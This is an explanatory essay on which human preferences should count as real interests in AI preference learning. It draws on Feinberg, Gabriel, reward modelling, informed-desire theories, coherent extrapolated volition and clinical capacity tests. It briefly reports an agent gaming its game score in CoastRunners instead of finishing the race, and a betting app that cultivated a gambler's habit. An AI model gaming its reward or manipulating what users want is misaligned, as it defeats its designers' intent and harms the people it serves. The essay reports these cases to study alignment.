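# Which human preferences count as proper interests for preference learning

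## Preferences, interests and what a learning system is given

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's choices, ratings or comparisons so that it predicts and serves what they prefer. Chatbot developers use it to teach a model which of two answers is better, and recommender systems use a similar method to pick the next video or product to show. This makes sense as long as people prefer roughly what is good for them, but often they don't. People want some things because they are ill or deluded, because somebody manipulated them, or because they grew up with so little that they stopped hoping for more. A system trained on their choices learns these preferences along with the others.

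The problem is older than machine learning. Doctors face it when a patient refuses treatment, and economists face it when they measure welfare by what people buy. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether the person shows it in choice, states it or only feels it. An interest is something whose fulfilment makes a person's life go better for them. Here, a preference counts as a proper interest if it passes whatever test determines which preferences others should respect or promote. There are several candidate tests, and they give different results.

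### Wanting a thing and having a stake in it

In ordinary English, a person can be interested in something that is not in her interests. *Utilitarianism and Interests* draws this distinction at the outset. The legal philosopher Feinberg worked it out in detail in *Harm and Self-Interest* because he needed it for his theory that harming a person means invading one of his interests. Feinberg says a person has an interest in something when he has a stake in it, meaning that he stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. He admitted that this definition is circular, since nobody could say what counts as gaining without already knowing what an interest is, but he kept it because the word "stake" brings out the link between interests and risk.

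He then divided interests into welfare interests and ulterior interests. Welfare interests are in what a person needs to pursue any other goal, such as health and enough money to live on. Ulterior interests are in stable, long-range goals that the person values at least partly for themselves, such as writing a book, raising a family or advancing a cause. Health is good for a person even if he does not want it, but finishing a book is good for its author only because she wants to finish it, and she loses that interest if she permanently stops wanting to.

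Even a strong want may not create an interest. A football fan with no bet on the match may long for his team to win and feel wretched when it loses, but he loses nothing beyond the disappointment. Feinberg held that a want creates an ulterior interest only if it is deep-rooted and stable, the person can reasonably hope to see it fulfilled, and her own efforts can influence the result. A sudden wish to go to the cinema does not meet these conditions.

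Feinberg rejected the view that becoming a better person is good for somebody who has no wish to be better. He describes a contented scoundrel, mean and greedy, who is "both evil and well off". His account therefore removes whims and adds necessities, but it does not exclude malicious preferences.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, made a different distinction, between wanting something in the behavioural sense of being disposed to pursue it and being genuinely attracted to it. This distinction matters for learning systems because a log of clicks is direct evidence only of the behavioural kind of wanting. The economist John Harsanyi would have distrusted any attempt by outsiders to sort a person's desires in this way. In a passage that the handbook chapter *Desire-fulfillment theory* quotes, he wrote that in deciding what is good for an individual "the ultimate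 criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

### Six things to align a machine with

This dispute carried over into AI research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) pointed out that "values" here can mean at least six things, and discussed each in turn.

The first target is instructions, under which the system does what a person tells it to do. A system that follows instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want, as in the story of King Midas. For example, an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled for points without ever finishing the race. The second target, expressed intentions, avoids this problem, but a person can sincerely intend something foolish or cruel.

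The third option is revealed preferences, which the system infers from what people do, ignoring what they say. The data are plentiful, and economists have studied the approach for decades. It has practical problems, because many different goals can explain the same behaviour and people rarely face emergencies, so there is little evidence of how they would choose in one. Gabriel's moral objections are more fundamental. People prefer things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction or because they want to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. And they adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had a life of misfortune may reconcile herself to deprivation more easily than someone raised in comfort.

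For the first three targets, a designer mostly observes, though somebody still has to choose whose behaviour goes into the data, and Gabriel asks whether the behaviour of sociopaths should. The fourth target, informed or ideal preferences, cannot be observed, because these are the preferences a person would have if she were rational and had the relevant facts. The designer has to apply what Gabriel calls a "corrective lens or filter" to the observed preferences, which means deciding which facts are relevant and what counts as a mistake in reasoning. On Hume's view of reason, harmful preferences can still pass this filter, because a fully informed person who reasons well about means can want to ruin himself or somebody else. Some philosophers therefore say that reason also rules out worthless ends, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but they do not agree on which ends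 are worthless.

The fifth target is the person's interest or well-being, "objectively speaking". Gabriel lists goods such as health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships, and he thinks people disagree less about these than about what reason demands. A system with such a list would not help its user with self-harm. However, somebody has to write the list and decide what happens when a user rejects an item on it. People are also not entitled to everything that is in their interest, since stealing may well be in the thief's interest. Gabriel therefore turns to the sixth target, values, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. He prefers this target, but he thinks the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral views can endorse, rather than to find the true morality and build it into the system.

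Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make the same complaint about economists' attempted repairs. Some economists leave out choices that people make under "ancillary conditions" like addiction, and others "launder" preferences by correcting them for bias. A ranking of options doesn't determine which conditions are ancillary or how much information counts as full information, so the economist has to decide on other grounds. One can accept this complaint and still doubt the proposed remedy, which is for designers to stop patching preferences and represent values directly, in a structured form that by the paper's own account has few implementations so far.

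### How a machine learns preferences

The usual procedure begins with a person who reads a prompt and two outputs, A and B, and picks one. The data set holds the prompt, the winner and the loser, many thousands of times over. Developers then fit a reward function r, which assigns a number to every output, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

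This is the Bradley–Terry model. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A scores one point higher, it is about 0.73, and if A scores two points higher, about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the score as an absolute utility. Developers fit r by adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is in effect a logistic regression on differences in score. Then they train the system to produce outputs that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Sepúlveda Coelho (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, still describes it as the dominant paradigm for alignment.

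The formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, an older assumption that people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). With two options and β set to 1, this becomes the formula above. When β is zero, choice is random, and as β approaches infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. The model therefore allows for error only as random noise around a true ranking. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that real people deviate from their best option in systematic ways. A delusion is an extreme example because it biases every choice in the same direction, and the fitting procedure can account for that bias only by changing r.

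The scores fitted to a person's choices do not depend on the reasons for those choices. If a man has ten chances either to place a bet or to move the money into savings, and he bets nine times, the best fit puts the probability of betting at 0.9, which makes the gap between the two scores ln 9, or about 2.2. A woman who spends the same sum on a day's birdwatching nine times out of ten, instead of saving it, also has a gap of 2.2, even if he is an addict who hates every bet and she is having the best years of her life. The fit uses only the prompt, the winner and the loser, so any two histories that produce the same entries produce the same r. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a person who puts career before relationships, whose choices look identical whether the motive is ambition or social pressure.

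*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single score determines them, only the difference between scores affects the choice, and comparisons are independent of one another and of who is judging. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices from a mixed group of judges cannot reveal how preferences vary within the group, so one cannot count on finding the unusual judges afterwards. Even data that met every assumption would not settle which preferences count as proper interests, because the assumptions concern only the form of preferences, and even a preference for starving can be transitive.

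How much this matters depends on who is choosing and about what. Paid annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they may favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that they also have wide latitude in deciding what "better" means. But their judgements are mostly narrow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe such ratings as assessing how good an answer is of its kind, for instance how well it follows instructions, rather than what is good for the user as a whole. An annotator comparing two summaries is unlikely to teach a system preferences that come from an eating disorder. The danger is greater when a system learns over months from users' choices about their own lives, as a recommender system or personal assistant may.

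### Five cases

The following five people are inventions, but of familiar types.

1. A woman with anorexia refuses food. She understands what will happen if she goes on refusing.
2. A man refuses medicine because he believes it is poison. No evidence shifts the belief.
3. A gambler bets most evenings. He had little taste for it until a betting app learned which offers brought him back and cultivated the habit.
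4. A woman raised in deprivation says she wants no schooling. Hardly anyone she grew up with had any, and she does not feel the lack.
5. A man wants a rival group to go without medical treatment. He is well, knows the facts and stands to gain nothing from it himself.

A reward model would handle all five easily, which is a problem. If a person always picks the same option, widening the gap between the options' scores always improves the fit, so the gap grows without limit unless developers restrain it. The man whose belief nothing can shift would therefore appear to have an exceptionally strong preference.

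Feinberg's distinction works better for some of these people than for others. The first woman and the man who fears poison both have a welfare interest in health, whatever they choose. But the woman's pursuit of thinness may also meet Feinberg's conditions for an ulterior interest, since it may be stable, long-range and within her power to achieve, and the conditions include nothing about where a goal came from. The gambler has a welfare interest in solvency that his betting threatens. The account gives an awkward result for the woman who wants no schooling. Schooling is a welfare interest of hers if her goals require it, but deprivation may have reduced her goals to ones that don't. Gabriel's list avoids this problem by including education, but using it means overruling her. The last man may have a real stake in the rival group's suffering if he has made it his life's cause.

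The betting app both learns from the gambler's preferences and shapes them, yet it does well by the standard of satisfying expressed preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that this standard cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that get compliance by shaping what people come to want.

### Three questions

Disagreements about such people often run together what is good for the person, what others must respect, and what a machine should learn.

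Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, distinguished preferences from interests using a choice between saving 10,000 acres of rain forest and getting an important boost to one's career. A person can prefer to save the forest even if that is not better for her. If satisfying any preference made her better off, self-sacrifice would be impossible. But if some of her preferences are not about her well-being, a morality that promotes only her well-being ignores much of what she cares about. Sobel therefore proposed an "autonomy principle", under which the informed person decides which of her concerns receive the weight she is due. On this principle, a preference is not improper merely because it concerns something beyond one's own life. The woman's preference for saving the forest and the man's preference that his rivals go untreated both concern such things, so his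 must be disqualified for some other reason.

Respect also covers what others may do to a person for her own good, and judging that something is good for her does not settle whether they may impose it. John Stuart Mill held that a person's own good is not enough to justify compelling him, though the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* notes that he exempted children and allowed bystanders to forcibly stop someone from stepping onto an unsafe bridge. The man who mistakes his medicine for poison is somewhat like the man at the bridge, because neither understands the danger he is in. The woman with anorexia does understand her danger, so Mill's exceptions fit her case less easily. Deception raises a similar problem. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes somebody who exaggerates the risks of smoking to make Sally quit, and so substitutes his own weighing of the goods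 at stake for hers. Likewise, food could be good for the woman with anorexia without anyone having the right to trick her into eating.

What a machine should learn is a separate question, partly because "learning" a preference can mean predicting a person's choices or adopting the preference as a goal. To be useful to the man who fears poison, an assistant must predict that he will refuse the medicine, but it need not treat his refusal as a goal to serve. In the standard procedure, developers fit r to predict choices and then train the system to maximise it, so the same function is used for both purposes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would separate these two uses by aligning an assistant with the norms of a good assistant instead of the user's preferences as they stand. The people affected would have to agree on those norms, which would still have to specify how the assistant should use the evidence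 it has. A person fasting for religious reasons leaves the same record of refused meals as the woman with anorexia, so a designer who wants the system to treat them differently has to specify what else it should consider.

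## Correcting preferences that rest on false or delusional beliefs

A designer could take into account what the person believes. A man who refuses his medicine because he wrongly thinks it is poison still wants to stay alive. He would take it if he knew it wasn't poison, so the designer can correct for his mistake without telling him what he ought to want. Many philosophers have defended a test of this kind, in which a preference counts if the person would still have it after losing their false beliefs. The test works very well in this case, but it is harder to apply when nobody can check the belief or when the error has changed what the person cares about.

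### The medicine case

The test begins by separating what the man wants for its own sake from what he wants only as a means. He values a cure at 10 and being poisoned at −100. Refusing leaves him as he is, which he values at 0. He has nothing against pills as such and avoids this one because of what he thinks it would do. If p is the probability he gives to its being poison, then taking it is worth

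10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

He puts p at 0.9, so the pill is worth −89 to him and he refuses it, which is sensible given what he believes.

The next step is to replace the false belief. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.001, which allows for occasional pharmacy mix-ups. Recalculating with this probability gives the pill a value of 9.89. By his own standards he should take it, since his original values of 10, −100 and 0 have not changed.

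The break-even point is p = 1/11, or about 9 percent. Even if a doctor talked him down from 90 percent to 10, he would still refuse, because at 10 percent the pill is worth −1. So a man who keeps refusing after being partly persuaded need not have another, hidden reason.

Another man might refuse the same pill because he is old and in pain and doesn't want more years. If he values a cure at −5, the pill is worth about −5.1 to him at the correct probability, so he would still refuse it. One way to tell the two men apart is to ask each whether he would take the pill if he were sure it was harmless.

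*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a simpler example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky offers several explanations of why giving him box A doesn't help. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it, and he would later wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and he would have asked for box B if he had known. These explanations all favor giving Fred box B, but they may not agree for the man with the fixed belief. If someone slipped him the medicine and he recovered, he might conclude that he had survived a poisoning, and be furious. He would then neither regret refusing the medicine nor be glad he was cured. The case for the pill therefore has to rest on what he was trying to achieve and what he would have chosen if he had known the facts, because his later feelings may never support it.

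### Four versions of the informed person

Harsanyi held that a person's own preferences are the final criterion of what is good for him, but accepted that people can want what is bad for them. He reconciled these claims by distinguishing manifest from true preferences, in an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). A person's manifest preferences are those he shows in his behaviour, including any that rest on mistakes. His true preferences are those he would have if he had all the relevant facts, "always reasoned with the greatest possible care", and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. When somebody irrationally wants something bad for him, his manifest preference conflicts with deeper preferences of his own.

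Only one of Harsanyi's conditions is about facts. His condition on states of mind excludes strong emotions that interfere with rational choice, but he gave no rule for distinguishing these from emotions that should inform the choice, such as grief. He also conceded that people often lack reliable information about each other's manifest preferences and know even less about their true ones. He needed a separate rule to exclude antisocial preferences because a well-informed person can be malicious.

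The philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure that a person might actually go through, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. She repeatedly confronts her desires with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, and Brandt counts the desires that survive as rational. He didn't mean any particular school of therapy. Loeb (1995) quotes his summary of the process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". In an example retold in Velleman (1988), *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt advises a Harvard professor weighing a job offer from Los Angeles to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

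To keep the procedure realistic, Brandt counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure to the evidence would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that what "would actually" happen is as hypothetical as what it was meant to replace. Delusions raise a more direct problem. A man whose belief no evidence shifts could be shown the evidence repeatedly and still refuse his medicine, and Brandt's test would then count his refusal as rational. To avoid this result, one has to stipulate that the man accepts the evidence, as Harsanyi in effect does, instead of waiting to see whether he will.

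Peter Railton's version distinguishes a person's actual self from an informed self, who knows everything about the actual self's situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. On this view, something is good for the actual self if the informed self would want him to want it. Murphy (1999) notes that Railton's theory is the only one in a group of similar theories to use these second-order desires, and that Brandt requires knowledge of established facts, while Railton requires full information. The second-order step is useful because what an informed person wants for herself can be a poor guide to what is good for her actual self. For example, a lost walker needs a map. If she knew the way, she would have no use for a map, but she would want her lost self to have one.

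Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that such an adviser couldn't reasonably want someone to have a desire that is irrational for him to have. Whether he could rationally come to have the desire depends on what information the adviser could reliably convey to him. In the medicine case, nothing conveys to the man that his pill is harmless, so on Shemmer's view the adviser couldn't reasonably want him to want it, even though it would cure him.

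Yudkowsky proposed a procedure of this kind for setting the goals of a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that people shared after this extrapolation. He called the result coherent extrapolated volition, using "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B although he chooses box A.

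Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to rely on an extrapolation of what a person would want. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how far the person contradicts herself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. Distance should weaken a positive instruction faster than a warning. Suppose people's distant extrapolated selves would probably attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow. Yudkowsky thinks that may be a reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but a much weaker reason to start filling people's lives with cheesecake.

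One of Yudkowsky's cases resembles that of the man who fears poison. This time Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled. His scheme gives muddled wishes less weight, and when there is too much muddle and spread, a young AI should not guess but leave the problem and call a programmer, or shut down safely. This is a surprisingly cautious answer to a mistake about a pill, though perhaps a sensible one for a machine with that much power.

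The proposal has since become more modest. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as a possible goal for a project's second AI. It says the first should probably do a limited task, partly because even terms like "know more" are complicated and value-laden. Where people's extrapolated wishes disagree, as they presumably would about pizza toppings, the AI should leave people alone.

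### Why correct preferences at all?

If something is good for a person because she wants it, it is odd to begin by changing what she wants. The philosopher David Enoch raised this objection in 2005, and Sobel (2009) replies to him in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Enoch compares the informed person to a well-maintained watch. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be nothing to repair. So a philosopher who corrects preferences seems to assume that some things are good for people whatever they want, and that corrected preferences are only better at detecting them.

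Sobel answers that there is something to get right, which is what the option is like. He imagines a test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure that she is equally hungry each time. They need no opinion about which flavour she ought to like, and can even run the test double-blind. Their aim is only that she respond to the ice cream as it is. Someone who wants a thing because of a misunderstanding is instead responding to it as she falsely imagines it.

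This seems right about the medicine, since the man is averse to poison and the pill isn't poison. But Sobel's reply justifies less than some versions of the test require. It supports giving a person accurate information about her options, including what living with them would feel like. It doesn't obviously support calming her down, which Harsanyi's condition on states of mind may involve, or making her more like the person she wishes she were.

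Accounts also differ on what new information may change. In Bernard Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix it from a bottle that holds petrol. Learning what is in the bottle would change his choice of ingredient but not his desire for a gin and tonic. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, would start from what people already want for its own sake and use information only to find the means to it. Sobel's own account allows information to create new desires. On that account, pineapple would be good for someone who has never tasted it and has no wish to, if he would love it once he did.

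The choice of correction makes no difference for the medicine, but it could matter a great deal for the woman who wants no schooling. If schooling would serve something she already cares about, such as her children's health, she can learn that through Hubin's narrower correction. If it would serve nothing she now wants, only a wider correction could help, by letting her discover what an education is like and want it as a result. The best-known objections to full-information theories apply mainly to this wider correction.

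### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had earlier called the whole approach unworkable. His best example is the first kiss. To compare all the first kisses she might have, a person would need to know what each would be like. But experiencing one would prevent her from learning what the others would be like as first kisses, because she would already have kissed someone.

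Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examined the same difficulty for whole lives. People imagine a "birds-eye point of view" from which they could survey every life open to them, but it would have to include the point of view of each person they might become, and one person may not be able to hold them all at once. The schooled version of the woman in the example knows what it is to read, but she can't also know, in the way her unschooled self does, what it is to live among people who don't read and not miss reading. Even if she could live each life in turn and forget it before the next, she would have to remember them all together to choose, and the problem would return.

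By 2009 Sobel thought that informed-desire theories were still the most plausible account of well-being, although he did not claim to have answered all the objections. His change of tone is reasonable because many choices require little information. A person can find out whether a pill is poisonous without surveying every possible life. Becoming informed gets harder as the number of experiences to compare grows, and it is hardest for choices about education, religion, or whether to have children.

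Velleman objected that the result depends on how one presents the facts, and Loeb raised a similar objection against Brandt. To convey the one-in-a-thousand chance that the pill is poisonous, one can tell the man that 999 of every thousand such pills are safe, or show him a film of somebody dying from the other one. Both are accurate, but the film is more vivid, so Brandt's demand for vividness seems to favour it. Using both doesn't remove the problem, because their order and the length of the film might matter. The presentation doesn't affect the calculation as long as it leaves the probability and the three values unchanged. It matters when it can change the values, as Brandt's procedure and Sobel's account both allow. So a designer who corrects only beliefs about means avoids most of Velleman's objection, but cannot help the woman who wants no schooling.

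### A better-informed stranger

Someone who could take in all the facts, neutrally presented, might change so much that the actual person would have little reason to listen to her. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, makes this point about economists who want to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were perfectly rational. The rational self may have different interests, and satisfying them could leave the actual person indifferent or deeply upset. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become the next chief, with a computer scientist absorbed in a question about a randomised Conway board, a kind of mathematical simulation. If the hunter learned everything the computer scientist knows, he might come to share the interest, but it isn't clear that he wanted this all along.

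Rosati's criticism is partly about authority. According to Norlin (1995), she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu says she objects that these theories identify a person with their current motives. On this reading, the theories can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because a person's ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu answers by counting the ideals among the motives, so that the informed self takes them into account from the start.

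Sobel replies with an everyday example. People ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for someone to refuse because the resulting desires would be alien to him. A thing isn't alien to someone just because he doesn't know he would like it. That is true of restaurants, and much the same holds for the man who fears poison, since he already wants to live. The reply is less convincing when the advice comes from a self who has given up most of what the actual person lives for.

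Yudkowsky built this worry into the proposal, since distance roughly measures how much of a stranger the extrapolated person is. He also thought that people shouldn't do much extrapolating for each other, because they do it badly and are too fond of interfering in each other's lives for their own good. In everyday life, he thought, they should go only as far as a friend would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer. He recognised exceptions, such as parents and children. His rule for friends would protect the second man, who doesn't want more years, but it would also leave the first man ill unless his delusion counts as another exception.

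### What makes a belief a delusion

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence. This definition concerns how a person holds the belief. A man who has misread the label on his medicine believes something false, but he isn't deluded, because he will change his mind when he reads it again. A delusion could also be true on this definition. For example, a husband whose wife is unfaithful may be certain of it for no reason he could defend.

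The definition also exempts beliefs to be expected from a person's culture, education and religious background. This makes medical sense because people get most of their beliefs from parents, teachers and neighbours, and check very few of them. Someone who believes what everybody around her believes has learned in the ordinary way, and her certainty doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with her. But if a man concludes on his own that his pharmacist is poisoning him, a doctor has reason to look for a cause other than ordinary learning. The exemption also has a political advantage, because without it psychiatrists would have to decide which religions were false before they could make a diagnosis, and small or foreign religions would probably be treated worst.

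The boundary between a delusion and a cultural belief is hard to draw. The cult leaders David Koresh and Marshall Applewhite both had devoted followers. Harvard Medical School researchers argued in 2011 that if these men had psychotic beliefs, then doctors can't require someone to be unable to keep a social group together to count as psychotic. It isn't obvious how many followers a belief needs before it becomes part of a culture. Peters and colleagues (1999) gave a questionnaire about delusional ideas to members of new religious movements and to psychotic patients. The two groups scored similarly, but the members of religious movements were less distressed by their ideas.

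In 1995 the psychiatrist Andrew Sims proposed criteria for telling a religious delusion from religious belief. In a delusion, the experience has the form of a recognised symptom, the person has other symptoms such as hallucinations or disturbed thinking, and their life afterwards looks more like the course of an illness than like an enriching experience. A doctor can apply most of these criteria without a view on whether God exists. But the last requires judging what enriches a life, and a doctor might judge unfairly a convert who gives away his savings and leaves his family.

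The exemption therefore helps a doctor decide whether somebody is ill, but not whether his preference is in his interest. Suppose everyone in a remote village believes the medicine is poison. A villager who believes this with probability 0.9 also values the pill at −89 and would gain 9.89 from taking it if he knew the truth. A designer who corrected only clinical delusions would leave him untreated because his neighbours share his belief. A designer who corrected every false belief would help him, but would have to decide which of a culture's beliefs are false.

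### Religious conviction

Deciding whether a belief about a medicine is false is usually easy, because there are trials. But a woman might refuse a treatment because she believes that God forbids it. Harsanyi's informed person has all the relevant facts, and whether God forbids the treatment is plainly relevant, but nobody can settle that question in a way that everyone would accept.

Replacing her certainty with a modest probability is not enough to change her decision, because her stakes are too high. Say she values the treatment at 10 if God permits it and at −1,000,000 if God forbids it, because she expects to suffer for it eternally. If q is the probability that God forbids it, she should refuse unless q is below about 1 in 100,000. Even if q is 0.01, the treatment is worth about −9,990 to her. To reverse her refusal, a designer would have to be almost certain that her religion is wrong.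 Few people could defend that much confidence to believers, and building it into a machine that serves them would be hard to call a neutral correction of facts.

She may also value obedience to God for its own sake, in which case her refusal rests partly on belief and partly on value. Yudkowsky describes a value that outlasts the belief it came with. Fred's people believe in celestial beings made of pure energy, and Fred hopes to become one so that he will no longer hate anyone. When his beliefs are extrapolated, he learns that there are no such beings, but his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger. A careful correction would keep that wish while removing the false belief. A woman who lost her faith might likewise go on fasting or keeping the Sabbath, or she might give up both, and nobody can tell from her present behaviour which she would do.

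Yudkowsky hoped that people who disagreed about religion could still agree on the procedure. He imagines Islamist terrorists who are programming a superintelligence and are afraid of getting it wrong. They would advise an atheist programmer to extrapolate the wishes of everyone in the world, including his own, because they expect everyone to accept Islam in the end. The atheist can follow the same advice with the opposite expectation. Arbital compares such people to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but accept the same experimental method, and acknowledges that agreement is easier before anyone knows the answer. The agreement is fragile because it depends on each side expecting to win, and Yudkowsky himself remarks that he wouldn't want the terrorists to discover that everybody ends up an atheist. The physicists would also both accept a measurement as settling the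 question, whereas a believer may regard a prediction that she would lose her faith as evidence that the extrapolation has gone wrong.

### When the delusion changes the values

In the medicine case the man's belief changed while his values stayed fixed, but a real delusion may change a person's values too. After years of fearing poison, for example, the man might come to loathe medicine itself. He feels that it defiles him and would rather stay ill than be cured by it. If he now values a cure by medicine at −20, then at the correct 0.001 probability of poison the pill is worth about −20.1 to him, and he refuses it even though he no longer thinks it is poison. The arithmetic alone doesn't distinguish him from the old man who didn't want more years.

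One could restore the values he had before he fell ill, which would give the answer most people want here. But in the years since, he may also have lost a parent, changed his politics or found religion, and restoring his earlier values would undo the ways these events changed them too. Some people also fall ill so young that they have no earlier adult values to restore.

One could instead tell the man how he came to loathe medicine and see whether he still loathes it. Yudkowsky's procedure includes something like this, since part of it is checking whether Fred would want a given desire included in his volition. In one example, Fred wants to kill Steve and gives public-spirited reasons, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. The man who loathes medicine may have no ideal that conflicts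 with his loathing in this way. He could accept the whole history, agree that it began with a false belief, and still be glad that the belief led him to what he now sees as the truth about medicine.

Changed values or mood may sometimes produce the belief. People with psychotic depression can have delusions of sin or guilt that match their mood. A woman who is sure she has done something unforgivable may want to be punished. If that wish follows from the belief and an ordinary view that the guilty deserve to suffer, correcting the belief removes the wish and leaves her moral views unchanged. But if the depression produced both the guilt and the wish, she may accept that she did nothing wrong and still feel that she deserves to suffer.

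Yudkowsky considered an extreme case of this problem, that of infants and people with Alzheimer's disease. He thought that if an AI extrapolated only from what is in such a person's mind, it might find too little there for the person even to want to be rescued, as others understand rescue. This was one reason he started from the wishes of humanity as a whole. That may well be kinder, but other people's values then supply what the person's own mind lacks.

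The woman with anorexia is a different case because she knows what will happen if she keeps refusing food. Some people with the illness have false beliefs about their bodies, and correcting those could help. But if she has no such beliefs, this method won't change her preference.

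## Clinical tests for preferences caused by mental illness

Doctors who treat patients like her have to decide whether to accept a refusal before anyone has settled what is good for a person. They ask whether the patient has the capacity to make this decision. If an adult has capacity, doctors must accept her refusal, and if she lacks it, someone else decides for her. In *The ability to value*, Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) base this practice on respect for autonomy and accept that a person with capacity may decide against her own interests as long as she doesn't wrong anybody else. Capacity tests therefore determine which decisions others must respect, and a preference that passes one may still be bad for the person who has it.

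### The four abilities

In the 1990s, the American researchers Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum identified four abilities that a patient needs for decision-making capacity, based on US court decisions. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues, 2016) describes these abilities. Understanding means grasping the information about the illness, the treatment, and its risks and benefits. Appreciation means recognising that this information applies to oneself. Reasoning means comparing the options logically. The fourth ability is expressing a choice.

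The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) is a semi-structured interview that covers all four abilities. *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* (Van Elburg, Danner and colleagues, 2021) calls it the gold standard in research on capacity. The interviewer is supposed to assess how the patient reaches her decision without considering what she decides.

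The interview works well for the man who thinks his medicine is poison. He may repeat the leaflet accurately, reason soundly and refuse clearly, but he fails on appreciation because he doesn't accept that the medicine could help him. The old man who doesn't want to live longer passes because he accepts that his medicine would help.

The law in England and Wales is similar. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The Act also forbids treating a person as incapable merely because her decision is unwise. Without this rule, a doctor could take a patient's refusal of treatment as proof of incapacity. Hermann and colleagues imagine a man who refuses two weeks in hospital because he won't leave his many plants. Most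 people would think him unwise, but the rule protects his decision if he understands the danger and weighs it against something he loves.

### Patients who pass

Some people with anorexia fail the ordinary test. The Prindle Institute quotes a patient who thought the illness couldn't kill her because "you have to be really thin to die, and I'm fat". She knew that starvation can be fatal but didn't think the danger applied to her, which is a failure of appreciation. The woman in the example doesn't make this mistake, but she still puts thinness first.

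Elzakkers, Danner and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa*, compared the MacCAT-T with clinicians' own judgement. Yager, Gaudiani and Treem (2022), in *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, report that study's totals. The 70 women in it were 27 on average and had been ill for almost nine years. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. On the MacCAT-T, 43 had full capacity and 25 had diminished capacity.

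These totals nearly match, but the two methods often disagreed about individual women. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, notes that 48 percent of the patients whose capacity clinicians thought diminished, or about 11 women, had full capacity on the MacCAT-T. Given the totals, about 13 others must have satisfied the clinicians but failed the interview. The two methods therefore disagreed on roughly 24 of the 68 women and agreed on roughly 44. If the methods had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 37 by chance.

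It is hard to say which method was at fault, because nobody has an independent measure of which patients had capacity. Elzakkers and colleagues note that clinicians tend to overestimate capacity and often disagree with each other, while critics of the MacCAT-T complain that it concentrates on thinking and neglects emotions and values. Many patients pass the interview, but that is a defect in it only if there is some other reason to think they should fail.

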